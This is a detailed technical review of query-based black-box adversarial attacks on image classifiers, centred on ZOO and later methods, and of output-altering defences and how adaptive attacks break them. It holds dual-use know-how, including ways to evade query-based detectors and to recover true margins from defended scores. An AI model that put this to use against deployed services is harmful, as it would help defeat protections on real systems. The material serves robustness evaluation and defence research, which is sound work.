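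Chen, Cheng and colleagues also used what the diffusion model had learned about how pictures of each class look. At every step, one extra query identifies the most probable wrong class, and the model removes noise in a way that favours that class. With ZOsignSGD and the larger budget, this lowered accuracy from 12.1% to 6.1%. It also made the pictures less natural, as measured by a standard statistical comparison with real photographs. Almost all of the attack's strength still came from the queries. In a separate test on ResNet-50, favouring the wrong class without changing the latent left accuracy at 85.2%, while changing the latent alone lowered it to 20.8%.

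A budget of 720 queries is far smaller than ZOO's, but the attack can change the pixels by any amount as long as the result looks natural. Its results therefore show how well an attacker can produce a convincing picture that gets the wrong label, without giving a useful estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

### Reusing old queries

Recent work on zeroth-order optimisation aims to get more information from queries the attacker has already made. ZoAR, by Qiu and colleagues, stores the random directions and losses from the last few iterations and uses all of them in each gradient estimate. It subtracts the average of the stored losses from each loss, which takes no extra query, whereas the standard one-sided method subtracts the loss of the unchanged picture.

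In an attack on a small MNIST network, ZoAR tried two new directions per iteration and kept the results from six iterations, so each estimate used 12 directions instead of 2. As long as the gradient has barely changed, this captures six times as much of it, measured by B/p, for the same number of new queries. Otherwise, the estimate is out of date. Qiu and colleagues prove that ZoAR estimates the average of the recent gradients, so a longer history reduces noise but increases the error from using old results.

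They counted the iterations before the first success, averaged over five runs, with two versions of Adam:

| Gradient estimate | Iterations with ZO-AdaMM | Iterations with R-AdaZO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random directions | 6,530 | 2,330 |
| Average of the last six standard estimates | 3,690 | 2,330 |
| ZoAR without old queries | 3,260 | 1,240 |
| ZoAR | 1,100 | 856 |

ZoAR's reported 5.92-fold speed-up was measured with ZO-AdaMM. The speed-up was 2.72-fold with R-AdaZO, which was already much faster than ZO-AdaMM, so the larger figure depends partly on a slow baseline.

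Step size probably explains some of the difference. ZO-AdaMM divides each step by the typical size of the raw estimates, so noisy estimates make the useful part of the step small. Averaging more directions reduces the noise and makes that part larger. R-AdaZO instead divides by the size of the running average, which is already less noisy, so averaging more directions helps it less.

Qiu and colleagues use "ZOO" to mean zeroth-order optimisation in general, so their "Vanilla ZOO" is the standard random-direction method in the table, not the ZOO attack. ZoAR's advantage over it in queries may be larger than 5.92-fold. If the standard method queries the unchanged picture at every iteration, it needs about 19,600 queries with ZO-AdaMM, compared with 2,200 for ZoAR. But the experiment measured only the time to the first success on a small network, and did not compare distortion.

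### Is coordinate descent still worth using?

Recent papers seem to have largely stopped using ZOO as a practical attack. It is not among the six methods that Chen, Cheng and colleagues adapted, and Tariolle and Yger chose Square Attack for their 2026 experiments. Two papers are too few to establish a trend, but choosing other methods makes sense for attacks with a few hundred or a few thousand queries.

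SimBA and the 2026 optimiser by Liang and colleagues still test one variable or a few at a time. The 2026 optimiser uses stored slopes for the other variables.

Coordinate descent works well when there are only a few dozen variables, because the attacker can measure the slope along each one and get the gradient without the noise of random directions. It also works well when a few variables matter far more than the rest and the search can learn which ones. Image gradients are too spread out for learning this to help much.

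Another natural use is an attack that may change only a few pixels, since it must find which pixels matter. Such an attack can still take many queries. Bhagoji and colleagues estimate that the greedy pixel search by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan takes 75,000 queries per picture, from about 150 iterations of 500 queries each.

ZOO's extra queries are hard to justify unless the aim is to reproduce the original attack. The best other case for it is an evaluator who runs the model on their own computer, can make many queries, and wants the smallest L2 distortion. ZOO's accurate slope estimates help near the end of the search, when a noisy step can easily add more distortion than it removes. But even for this goal, Tu and colleagues found that AutoZOOM reached similar distortion on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with only one random direction per step.

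## What must a real service accept and return for the attack to work?

Evaluators who run a model on their own computer can feed it any numbers and read its output at full precision. Chen and colleagues tested ZOO this way, assuming that the attacker could send unlimited queries and get back a probability for every class. An online service may accept only ordinary image files, return only a few rounded scores, and detect when a customer repeatedly sends nearly identical images. Any of these restrictions can stop ZOO as published, although a larger step or a different loss often gets around them.

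### Pictures with 256 brightness levels

In an ordinary image file, neighbouring brightness levels are about 0.0039 apart, roughly 40 times ZOO's step of 0.0001. To measure the slope at a pixel with level 100, ZOO needs to query levels 100.03 and 99.97, but both round to 100 when the attacker saves the files. The service receives the original picture twice and returns the same probabilities, so the measured slope is zero for every pixel. The slope of the squared distance is also zero there, so ZOO-ADAM never changes the picture.

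The attacker could add a random fraction of a level to each stored pixel value before starting. About 5% of the time, the two queries would then round to different levels. The files would differ by a whole level, but the formula would still divide by 0.0002, overstating the slope about 20-fold. The average over many measurements would be right, but about 19 out of 20 measurements would be zero.

Moving the pixel by one whole level each way is much simpler and also improves the estimate. The next table uses the same assumptions as the earlier error calculation: a loss near 12, 32-bit arithmetic and a third derivative of at most 1.

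| Step each way | Slope error from the curve's shape | Slope error from rounding | Curvature error from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (ZOO) | 0.000000002 | 0.0095 | 381 |
| 1 level (0.0039) | 0.000003 | 0.00024 | 0.25 |
| 4 levels (0.0157) | 0.00004 | 0.00006 | 0.016 |

The larger step has two disadvantages. The two queries are 39 times as far apart, so they fall on opposite sides of a kink more often. A file also has no level below black or above white, so the attacker has to use the one-sided formula for pixels at either extreme, which include most pixels in an MNIST digit.

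The small noise picture that ZOO uses on ImageNet needs a larger step for another reason. Each of its values affects a patch of about 350 pixels, strongly at the centre and weakly at the edges. If the attacker raises one value by a single level, rounding removes every pixel change smaller than half a level from the file. About 54 pixels still change, each by a full level. The attacker still measures a useful slope for the middle of the patch, but a step of several levels would reproduce the patch more faithfully.

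Rounding also affects the finished picture. ZOO's average untargeted distortion of 1.199 on Inception v3 amounts to about 0.6 levels per pixel value. If the unrounded values are spread evenly between levels, rounding them to save the file changes the picture by an L2 distance of about 0.59, about half the attack's distortion. The attacker therefore has to check that the saved file still fools the classifier. If it doesn't, Carlini and Wagner's repair, which adjusts one pixel value at a time, would take more queries.

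These calculations assume a lossless format such as PNG. JPEG compression discards fine detail and may remove a change to a single pixel. A service that shrinks large photographs before classifying them may also remove it.

### Rounded, shortened and independent scores

Whether the softmax's normalising term still cancels in the log-probability margin depends on what the service does to its scores before returning them.

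| What the service returns | Does the normalising term cancel? | Can a targeted attack start? |
|---|---|---|
| Every probability, in 32-bit precision | Yes | Yes, unless the target's probability is below about 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| Every probability, to four decimals | Yes, but rounding errors remain | Only if the target has at least 0.00005 |
| Every probability, to two decimals | Yes, but rounding errors remain | Only if the target has at least 0.005 |
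| The few largest probabilities | Yes, for the classes on the list | Only if the target is on the list |
| An independent score for each class | There is no such term | Yes, with a different formula |
| 1 for one class and 0 for the others | No, because log 0 is not a finite number | No |

Rounding the probabilities barely affects the loss itself when neither class has a probability near zero. For the picture of a 3, with 8 as the target, the exact margin is 2. Rounding to four decimals gives 2.0001, and rounding to two gives 1.98.

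The slope is harder to measure because it depends on a small difference between two losses. Suppose brightening a pixel lowers the margin at a rate of 0.2. Between one level darker and one level brighter, the margin changes by 0.0016 and the probability of class 8 by about 0.00016. If the service returns probabilities to four decimals, the last digit will change by one or two, but at two decimals the returned value will usually stay the same.

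A larger step helps up to a point. With four decimals, rounding can shift this loss by up to 0.0005. The earlier formula then gives a best step of about 0.11, or 29 levels, with a slope error of at most 0.006. With two decimals, rounding can shift the loss by up to 0.05, and the best step rises to 0.53. No pixel can move that far both up and down, and the error could reach 0.14 when the slope itself is only 0.2.

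Coarse scores are another reason to search over a small noise image or use random directions, because changing many pixels together can move the loss further than changing one.

A targeted attack can't start if the service rounds the target class's probability to zero. In the bagel experiment, "grand piano" had a probability of 0.000006, which would round to zero at four decimal places. Rounding to two decimal places would give zero for most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes on any picture, since at most 200 of them can have a probability of 0.005 or more.

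Chen and colleagues define log 0 as minus infinity, which makes the loss infinite for both queries. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives an invalid number, which in ordinary code would stay in Adam's averages. Adding a tiny constant before taking the logarithm prevents this, but the slope is then zero.

An untargeted attack is easier to start. With scores rounded to two decimals, the service would return 0.97 for "bagel" and 0.01 for the runner-up, "guillotine", so the loss is finite. The loss would still change in large jumps, because the score for "guillotine" would stay at 0.01 until its probability passed 0.015.

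Some services list only the most probable classes. The log-probability margin between any two listed classes is still exact, even if the service rescales the list to add up to 1, because rescaling divides every probability by the same number. An untargeted attack needs only the top two classes. If the target class of a targeted attack isn't listed, the attacker knows only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one shown.

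Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, describe a way round this that they credit to Ilyas and colleagues. The attacker starts with a picture of the target class, so the target is on the list from the beginning, and gradually changes the picture to look more like the original while keeping the target label. Khan and colleagues note that this approach is uncommon and had worked only in a limited setting.

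Even a single score is enough for an untargeted attack. If the service returns only "3, 0.867", the attacker knows that the other classes share 0.133 and can minimise log(0.867/0.133), which starts at 1.87. This is close to the margin of 2, but it compares the 3 with all the other classes combined. It reaches zero when the 3 has a probability of 0.5, and with many classes the label may not change until that probability is well below 0.5.

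Services that tag photographs may give each label its own score, because a picture can show both a dog and a beach. A common way to calculate such a score from a logit is the sigmoid function:

Sₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−Zₖ))

The picture of a 3, with logits of 5, 1 and 3, would get scores of 0.993, 0.731 and 0.953. The difference between the logarithms for 3 and 8 is only 0.04, because both scores are close to 1. The attacker should use the log-odds instead:

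log( Sₖ / (1 − Sₖ) ) = Zₖ

This recovers every logit exactly, which is impossible from softmax outputs alone. It also recovers the margin of 2, so a targeted attack can start as long as the scores have enough digits. The attacker's goal may need to change, though, because a tagging service might show every label that scores above some threshold. The attacker would then have to push the target's score above the threshold or the original label's score below it.

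An attacker therefore needs to know more than that a service returns probabilities, as Bhagoji and colleagues reported of IBM, Google and Clarifai in 2017. Chen and colleagues also mention apps that return a ranking, which would give ZOO no scores to use. An attacker can find out most of this with a few queries. Scores that sum to more than 1 can't come from one softmax, and the number of decimals is visible in the response. Sending the same file twice shows whether the answers repeat, and changing one pixel by one level shows whether the scores change.

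### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation produces an extreme case of scores that round to zero. The defended network learns from an earlier network's probabilities at a high softmax temperature, and becomes more confident when it runs at a temperature of 1, as *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) explains.

Training at a temperature of 100 made Carlini and Wagner's logits about 83 times larger. The same factor would turn the logits for the picture of a 3 into 415, 83 and 249. The gap between the logits for 3 and 8 would grow from 2 to 166, and the probability of an 8 would fall to about 10⁻⁷². The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the model would return probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.

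Returning exactly 1 for the leading class does little harm, because the true logarithm is almost zero anyway. The zeros for the other two classes remove everything the attacker needs, including which of them is closer to winning. A target's probability stays above zero only if its distilled logit is less than about 103 below the leader's. Before distillation, that gap would be about 1.2, so the target would already have been at least 29% as probable as the leader.

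This depends on the number format, not on the network's robustness. 64-bit arithmetic can represent probabilities as small as about 10⁻³²⁴, which allows gaps of up to 744. If the same network calculated and returned its softmax in 64 bits, the attacker could recover the gap of 166.

White-box results also suggest that the distilled network has lost information in its output without becoming harder to fool. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified an earlier attack that distillation had almost completely blocked. Their main change was to divide the logits by 100 before the softmax. Against the distilled network, the modified attack, which changes as few pixels as possible, succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST pictures, changing an average of 36.4 pixels. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. An outsider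 can also divide log-probabilities by 100, but only if none of the probabilities needed for the attack has become zero.

Khan and colleagues nevertheless report that ZOO almost always succeeds on distilled networks. Its success rate was 99% for untargeted attacks on MNIST and 100% for targeted attacks on MNIST and both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10. If the networks had been distilled at a temperature of 100 and returned 32-bit probabilities, most of these attacks should have had no slope to follow.

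The paper doesn't give the temperature or explain how the attack handled zeros. Khan and colleagues trained their models with code from the ZOO project and based their attack on the released version. In the instructions published with that code, Chen and colleagues list an option to use logits, which they describe as available only to a white-box attacker, and they leave it out of their example commands for ZOO. So the attack was meant to use probabilities, but the instructions don't cover distilled models.

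Several explanations would fit. A training temperature of 5 might turn a logit gap of 12 into about 60, which 32-bit probabilities can still represent. The networks might have kept their high temperature after training. The software might have calculated log-probabilities directly from the logits, which avoids the zeros but uses information that an outside attacker wouldn't have. Adding a tiny constant to the probabilities before taking the logarithm would not be enough, because it leaves the loss flat.

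The published descriptions do not show which of these happened. One could find out by running the attack on a network distilled at temperature 100 and printing the probabilities the attack receives. Until then, the result is weak evidence that an outsider could attack such a network through its rounded output.

### Models that change in steps

Chen and colleagues write that ZOO could in principle attack any classifier that turns an input into probabilities, although they tested only neural networks. A decision tree is such a classifier, but it has no useful slopes. It checks a series of conditions, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.43, and returns the probabilities stored at the end of the path. These probabilities don't change until a pixel crosses a threshold, so even exact gradients would be zero almost everywhere.

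A forest, or group of trees, has more thresholds but the same problem. Suppose a forest compares one pixel with ten thresholds spread evenly between black and white. Queries 0.0001 either side of the pixel's value will straddle a threshold about 0.2% of the time. Queries 0.2 either side will straddle about four thresholds, though some may belong to branches that this picture never reaches.

This is a good reason for a toolkit to use much larger steps than ZOO. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.zeroth_order_optimization* sets the step to 0.2 by default, while a comment in the code still gives the original value of 0.0001. RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute, uses a step of 5.0 in an example that attacks a tree model. The inputs to a tree are often quantities such as ages or prices, and the right step depends on their units.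 A step of 5.0 would make no sense for pixels between 0 and 1.

With such a large step, the quotient gives the average slope over a wide interval, not the slope at the current input. If a threshold lies 0.15 above a pixel's value, the attacker learns that a large increase would help, but an update of 0.01 leaves the output unchanged. The search needs about 15 updates in the same direction to reach the threshold, and the squared-distance penalty rises faster with each one.

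Holistic AI's version also differs from ZOO in using the plain probability margin, which affects its results. Chen and colleagues rejected this margin for neural networks, but it may be safer for trees. The training examples at the end of a path often all belong to one class, so the other classes have a probability of exactly zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. RBC Borealis instead takes logarithms of the tree's probabilities in its example.

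By default, Holistic AI's attack also changes one variable at a time and stops after 20 iterations for each of ten values of c. Each iteration uses two queries to measure the slope and one to check the result, so the attack makes at most 600 queries per input, compared with up to 6.9 million for the original attack on an MNIST digit. It checks every second iteration whether the loss has fallen, and can stop much earlier if it hasn't. If the first three variables it measures all have a slope of zero, the run for that value of c ends there.

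The code also adds the whole accumulated change to the input again at every iteration, so a single update of 0.01 in the first iteration grows to 0.2 by the twentieth unless later updates alter it. This may help the attack cross a tree's thresholds, but it differs from the update rule Chen and colleagues describe.

A successful run of this attack may therefore give only a loose upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a failed run is very weak evidence that the model is robust. Model comparisons that use the toolkit's ZOO attack should at least report the step, the number of iterations and the loss.

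### A long run of nearly identical pictures

A service that accepts and returns everything ZOO needs could still detect the attack from its queries. In each iteration, ZOO sends 256 pictures that each differ from the current one in a single variable. On a small picture with a step of one level, the two pictures that test the same pixel are only 0.008 apart in L2 distance, and pictures that test different pixels are 0.006 apart. By comparison, two digits that differ completely in 100 pixels are 10 apart. A service that compares each new picture with the customer's recent ones would find this pattern quickly.

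A detector that remembers earlier queries, often called a stateful detector, can use the hundreds of thousands that led to an adversarial picture to detect the attack, even if the final picture passes for an ordinary photograph. Chen and colleagues describe detectors that instead test whether a single picture looks statistically unusual, and note that Carlini and Wagner's attack got past ten of them.

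ZOO's queries are hard to disguise because each measurement compares two almost identical pictures. Suppose the attacker gives every query a slightly different brightness, which changes the loss by about 0.01. The pixel under test changes the loss by only 0.0016, so the brightness differences hide the slope from the attacker too. Using the same brightness for both pictures in a pair preserves the slope but leaves the pictures nearly identical. The attacker could send them from different accounts, but each account would still send many versions of one picture.

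A limit on queries may be enough to stop ZOO, even if the service doesn't compare the pictures it receives. At 1,000 queries a day, the 384,000 that Chen and colleagues allowed for an untargeted ImageNet attack would take more than a year, and the bagel attack would first succeed after almost 11 years. Later attacks that need only a few hundred or a few thousand queries would finish within days under the same limit.

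Comparing pictures also has drawbacks for the service, which has to store some record of earlier queries and search it each time. Honest customers also send near-duplicates, such as consecutive frames of a video or several shots of the same scene, so a strict detector would block some of these customers. To catch an attacker with many accounts, the service would have to compare pictures across customers, which makes both problems worse.

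An attacker could get around both a query limit and a detector of this kind by running the whole search on a substitute model and sending the service only the finished picture. The attack would then work only if the picture also fooled the service's model, and low-distortion targeted examples rarely transfer between models.

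## Can altered scores stop the attack, and do they make the model robust?

The operator of a service can change the scores it returns without retraining the model. Adding small random errors to the probabilities is enough to stop ZOO as published, and newer defences distort the scores in more elaborate ways. Most of these defences never change the predicted label, so every adversarial example for the original model still works. The defences make adversarial examples harder to find, which may be useful on a service that limits queries, but they don't make the model more robust.

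### Noise in the probabilities

ZOO divides the difference between two losses by 2h. With h = 0.0001, this multiplies any error in the difference by 5,000. The logarithm also magnifies errors in small probabilities, because an error of e in a probability p changes its logarithm by about e/p.

Khan and colleagues propose adding fresh, normally distributed noise to every returned probability. Suppose the noise has a variance of 0.000001, so the typical error is 0.001. For the picture of a 3, with probabilities of 0.867 for class 3 and 0.117 for class 8, the typical errors in the two logarithms are 0.0012 and 0.0085. The margin then has a typical error of 0.0086, and the difference between two margins has one of 0.0122. The slope estimate divides that difference by 0.0002, so its typical error is 61. If the true slope is 0.2, the estimate has the right sign barely more than half the time.

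Ordinary customers would hardly notice this noise, because it can change the predicted label only when the two largest probabilities are within a few thousandths of each other. Khan and colleagues found no loss of test accuracy even with a variance of 0.0001.

In their experiments, noise with a variance of 0.000001 was enough to block ZOO. They then tested an attacker who knows about the noise, sends each picture 10, 50 or 100 times, averages the answers and runs twice as many iterations. This did not restore the attack, which fits the example, where averaging 100 answers cuts the error only tenfold, from 61 to 6.1. Cutting it to 0.2, the size of the slope, would take about 93,000 answers per picture.

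The white-box Carlini and Wagner attack did recover when it averaged over a few answers. Backpropagation doesn't subtract one noisy output from another, so it doesn't multiply the noise by 5,000. The slope of log(p + e) is the slope of p divided by p + e. For class 8 in the example, noise of 0.001 changes that slope by about 1%.

Khan and colleagues also argue that averaging can't fully remove the error, because the logarithm of a noisy probability is slightly lower on average than the logarithm of the true one. That is correct, but in the example this bias changes the slope by less than 0.01%, and the random error is a far bigger obstacle. The bias becomes serious only when a probability is about as small as the noise, and an attacker can reduce the bias by averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm.

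### Would a wider step defeat the noise?

Khan and colleagues gave their adaptive attacker more answers and more iterations, but they report no test with a larger h. That is an obvious test because the slope error is proportional to 1/h. The next table continues the example with a true slope of 0.2.

| Step h | Slope error, one answer per picture | Right sign | Slope error, average of 100 answers | Right sign |
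|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (ZOO) | 61 | 50% | 6.1 | 51% |
| 0.001 | 6.1 | 51% | 0.61 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 63% | 0.061 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.061 | 99.9% | 0.006 | 100% |

Raising h from 0.0001 to 0.1 reduces the noise as much as averaging a million answers would, without extra queries. The wider step adds some error from curvature and from crossing more kinks, but here that error would probably be much smaller than the noise the step removes.

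Another result from the same paper suggests that the distance between queries matters. Khan and colleagues also attacked 100 ImageNet pictures with NES. Each NES query changes every pixel, so it usually moves the loss much further than a tiny change to one pixel does. NES still succeeded 73% of the time with a variance of 0.0001, a hundred times the level that stopped ZOO, but only 2% of the time at 0.01. The ZOO and NES tests weren't designed as a comparison, so they don't isolate the effect of that distance.

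A wider step would not help the attack on every picture. In the bagel experiment, "grand piano" started with a probability of 0.000006. Noise of 0.001 would hide that value and make the returned probability negative about half the time, so its logarithm would not exist. Even the average of 100 answers would have an error about 17 times the probability. Noise therefore protects confident models more than the example suggests, especially against targeted attacks. The experiments show that noise stops ZOO with its default step, but not that it stops attacks using measured slopes in general.

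### Multiplying the logits by a random number

*Random Logit Scaling*, published in July 2026, describes a defence that draws a random positive number m for each query and multiplies every logit by it before applying the softmax. This is equivalent to using a softmax temperature of 1/m, so the attacker sees the true margin multiplied by m. Because m is positive, the classes stay in the same order and the label never changes.

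The picture of a 3 has a margin of 2. If m multiplies that margin by 3 for one query and by 7 for the next, the attacker sees margins of 6 and 14, and ZOO calculates a slope with a magnitude of 40,000. A wider step helps less here than it did against added noise. If m is uniform between 0.5 and 10, the typical slope error with h = 0.1 is still about 39, while the true slope times the average m is about 1.

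*Random Logit Scaling* tests five score-based attacks that came after ZOO, but not ZOO itself. Each attack could make up to 10,000 queries per picture and change each pixel value by up to 0.05. The table gives their success rates on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50.

| Attack | No defence | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| Bandit | 99.6% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
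| Square Attack | 100% | 59.6% | 48.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 24.5% | 21.4% |
| ZOsignSGD | 79.2% | 51.8% | 48.5% |

The defence disrupts all five attacks. With the wider range of m, Square Attack used only 14 queries on average when it succeeded. Many of those successes probably needed so little searching that the scores hardly mattered.

Averaging works better against this defence than it did against noise in the ZOO experiment. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Square Attack succeeded 36% to 40% of the time with one answer per picture, depending on the range of m, and 72% to 74% of the time with averages of 100 answers. The paper concedes that an attacker who can repeat queries often enough may be able to remove the randomness.

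The paper reports only one adaptive attack on its own defence, averaging, but a better one seems possible. Every gap between two log-probabilities grows by the same factor m, so the ratio of two gaps doesn't depend on m. For the picture of a 3, the gap between classes 3 and 8 is 2, and the gap between classes 3 and 5 is 4. With m = 3 they become 6 and 12, and with m = 7 they become 14 and 28, so the ratio is always 0.5. The ratio falls to zero exactly when class 8 becomes as probable as class 3, so an attacker could minimise it instead of the margin and ignore m.

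This needs at least three classes, and probabilities that haven't rounded to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, a gap of 2 leaves a nonzero probability only if m is below about 52, so with m up to 1,000 about 95% of the answers would be useless. But the paper's threat model lets the attacker see the scaled logits, which don't have this problem. Until someone tests such an attack, the success rates in the table are weak evidence of how well the defence would work against an informed attacker.

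The defence also makes the scores less useful to honest customers. The same image of a 3 might get a probability of 67% on one query and 99.995% on the next. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy rose from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%.

### Making progress look like failure

An attacker can reduce the effect of random changes to the scores by repeating a query. Some defences avoid this by using a fixed rule, so the same picture always gets the same scores. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022), or AAA, adjusts the scores so that the attacker's loss often rises when the true margin falls.

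*Dashed Line Defense* gives formulas for the two versions of AAA, which both divide the possible margins into intervals of length τ, usually 6. In the linear version, a true margin L between 0 and 6 appears to the attacker as 6 − L. If the attacker lowers the margin from 2 to 1.9, the observed margin rises from 4 to 4.1, and the attack rejects the change. The same reversal happens within all the other intervals.

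This has a simple remedy, which is to maximise the observed loss instead of minimising it. The second version therefore uses a sine wave, so that the slope is reversed in some places and not in others. With the usual settings, the formula simplifies to:

observed margin = L + 4.2 · sin(πL/3)

The slope is reversed when L is between about 1.7 and 4.3, and in the same part of each later interval. An attacker who starts at a true margin of 5 and minimises the observed margin gets stuck at a true margin of about 4.3, where the observed margin is 0.2. To get further, the attacker has to let the observed margin rise to 5.8.

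Two papers from 2026 break this version in much the same way. The attacker minimises until nothing improves for several steps, then maximises until that stalls, and keeps switching between the two. *Random Logit Scaling* calls this the Pendulum attack. When the attacker switched after ten failures, Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 classifier rose from 45.8% to 81.4%. The successful attacks needed 2,946 queries on average instead of 115, still well within the limit of 10,000.

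### Breaking the curve into pieces

The reversing attack works because a smooth curve always runs in one direction for a while. *Dashed Line Defense*, published in February 2026, removes that regularity. It cuts each interval into narrow strips and alternates between two lines. With τ = 6 and the paper's other settings, a true margin L between 0 and 6 appears as one of these:

- 1.8 + 0.7L on half of the strips
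- 1.8 − 0.3L on the other half

As the true margin increases, the first line rises and the second falls. True margins of 2, 1.9 and 1.85 appear as 3.2, 1.23 and 1.245. An attacker minimising the apparent margin accepts the step from 3.2 to 1.23 but rejects the next one, because the margin appears to rise to 1.245. Every smaller true margin in that interval also appears as more than 1.23, so the search gets stuck.

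The paper tested this with Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, allowing up to 2,500 queries and a change of up to 0.05 per pixel value. The table gives the accuracy of a WideResNet classifier under attack, so higher figures mean a better defence. Simulated annealing is a search that sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a local optimum.

| Search tactic | No defence | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed lines |
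|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

The dashed lines resist the reversing attack much better than AAA does. Simulated annealing, which the paper treats as the worst case for its defence, is too weak to show what a determined attacker could do. It leaves even the undefended model with 58.1% accuracy, while the ordinary attack leaves 1.6%.

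The paper also proves that, against a version that picks between the two lines at random, an ordinary search with unlimited queries succeeds with a probability of at most p^⌊(τ−ε)/ε⌋, where p is the chance of getting the rising line and ε limits how far one step can change the margin. With p = 0.5, τ = 6 and ε = 0.5, this limit is about 0.05%, which makes the defence look even stronger. In the experiment, the ordinary search succeeded on 28% of pictures against the fixed version. The theorem assumes small steps and a starting margin of at least τ, and Square Attack changes whole patches of the picture at once.

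An attacker who knows the defence's settings can also use the published formulas to calculate the true margin from an altered one. The rising line never gives a value below 1.8 and the falling line never gives one above it, so the attacker can tell which line produced an observed margin. An observed 3.2 must come from the rising line, so the true margin is (3.2 − 1.8)/0.7 = 2. An observed 1.23 must come from the falling line, so the true margin is (1.8 − 1.23)/0.3 = 1.9. For larger margins, the attacker first subtracts the start of the interval.

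An attacker who recovers the true margin this way can run ZOO, or any other score-based attack, as if there were no defence. An attacker who doesn't know the settings would first have to estimate them, for example by changing a picture gradually and recording where the scores jump. The paper argues that the attacker can't tell the two lines apart, but it doesn't test this attack.

### Pointing the attacker in another direction

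Javeri and colleagues, who published the Gradient Confusion Defense in October 2026, try to control the gradient that the attacker measures. For each query, the defence does the following:

1. It calculates how every logit depends on every pixel, which the operator can do because they have the weights.
2. It uses this to work out how the exposed loss should depend on the logits if its gradient is to oppose the true one.
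3. It searches for a set of probabilities that comes as close as possible to that dependence, while limiting how much the probabilities may change in total.
4. If the label has changed, it adjusts the scores to restore it.

On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% and SignHunter's from 99.0% to 14.5%. Both attacks were limited to 1,000 queries per picture and a change of 0.05 per pixel value. The defence adds about 15% to the model's response time. It also distorts the probabilities more than the other defences tested. On ImageNet, it moved an average of about 0.29 of the total probability from some classes to others, compared with about 0.16 for random scaling and 0.14 for AAA.

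The measured gradients don't fully match the theory behind the method. According to the paper's theory, the method helps against slope-based attacks when the exposed gradient points more than 90° away from the true one. But many of the angles the paper measured on ten ImageNet pictures were near 50°, and the average on ten CIFAR-10 pictures stayed between 25° and 28°. A small step in a direction 50° off still lowers the true loss at 64% of the best possible rate, so these angles should slow a slope-based attack without stopping it.

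The choice of loss may matter more. In the ZOO paper, Chen and colleagues rejected the plain difference between two probabilities and used the difference between two log-probabilities instead. Javeri and colleagues assume that the attacker minimises the plain difference, and wrongly cite the ZOO paper among the attacks that do so.

The defence works by choosing the probabilities that appear in the formula for the loss's slopes. For the plain difference, the slopes depend on those probabilities. With the original probabilities for the picture of a 3, the loss rises by 0.217 per unit of the logit for class 3, and falls by 0.205 for class 8 and 0.012 for class 5. For the log-probability margin, the three slopes are 1, −1 and 0 whatever probabilities the defence chooses.

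The method's derivation therefore gives no reason to expect protection against ZOO's loss. The defence might still disrupt ZOO, because it recalculates the returned probabilities for every picture, which also changes the log-probability margin. But nothing directs that effect away from the true gradient, and it may be weaker or just erratic. Running the same attacks with the log-probability margin would settle the question.

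The paper's adaptive tests don't do this; they cover averaging and the Pendulum attack. Averaging can't help against a fixed rule, because repeating a query returns the same answer. On an ImageNet vision transformer, Square Attack succeeded 24.0% of the time with averaging and 30.1% with Pendulum, both worse than the ordinary version's 33.8%.

### Hidden gradients and nearby adversarial examples

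Random scaling, AAA, the dashed lines and Gradient Confusion are all meant to preserve the predicted label. An adversarial example depends only on the label, so if a defence preserves the label of every input, the nearest adversarial example is as close to the original picture as before. In the earlier two-pixel example, the label changes where the pixels are equal, at an L2 distortion of 0.1414. Multiplying the logits by 7, or replacing a margin of 2 with 4, doesn't move that boundary.

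So an attacker who finds an adversarial example by another route can use it unchanged. A white-box attacker can run the attack on the model without the defence. An outsider can use a substitute model, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the output does nothing to stop such transfer attacks. An outsider can also use a decision-based attack, which needs only labels. *Random Logit Scaling* and *Dashed Line Defense* both say that their methods offer little or no protection against decision-based attacks, although *Random Logit Scaling* adds that the best of these need thousands of queries, while score-based attacks can succeed with dozens.

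That difference has some practical value, because an attacker who has to pay for queries or risks detection may give up. But this protection depends on the attacker's limited budget, and experiments can easily make it look like a property of the model.

For example, *Random Logit Scaling* reports that raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 queries in one test increased the attack's success rate only from 44.5% to 46.2%, and takes this as a sign of "genuine robustness". But in the main tests, Square Attack fooled all four undefended classifiers on every picture, within the same limit on changes to the pixels. Those altered pictures would fool the defended classifiers too. The success rate levelled off because the search got stuck while such pictures remained to be found.

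Gradient masking, which hides useful gradients but leaves the adversarial examples in place, can also stall a white-box search. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all presented as resistant to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the original papers' distortion limits.

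Defences can hide gradients in three ways. Some include a calculation with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Some change the picture or the network at random, so the gradient differs each time it is computed. Others pass the picture through so many steps that backpropagation produces gradients that are close to zero or extremely large.

If a calculation has no slope, the attacker runs the model normally but substitutes a smooth approximation of that calculation during backpropagation. If the model uses randomness, the attacker averages gradients over many random draws. If the model runs a long chain of steps, the attacker changes variables, much as Carlini and Wagner did with tanh, to avoid differentiating through the chain.

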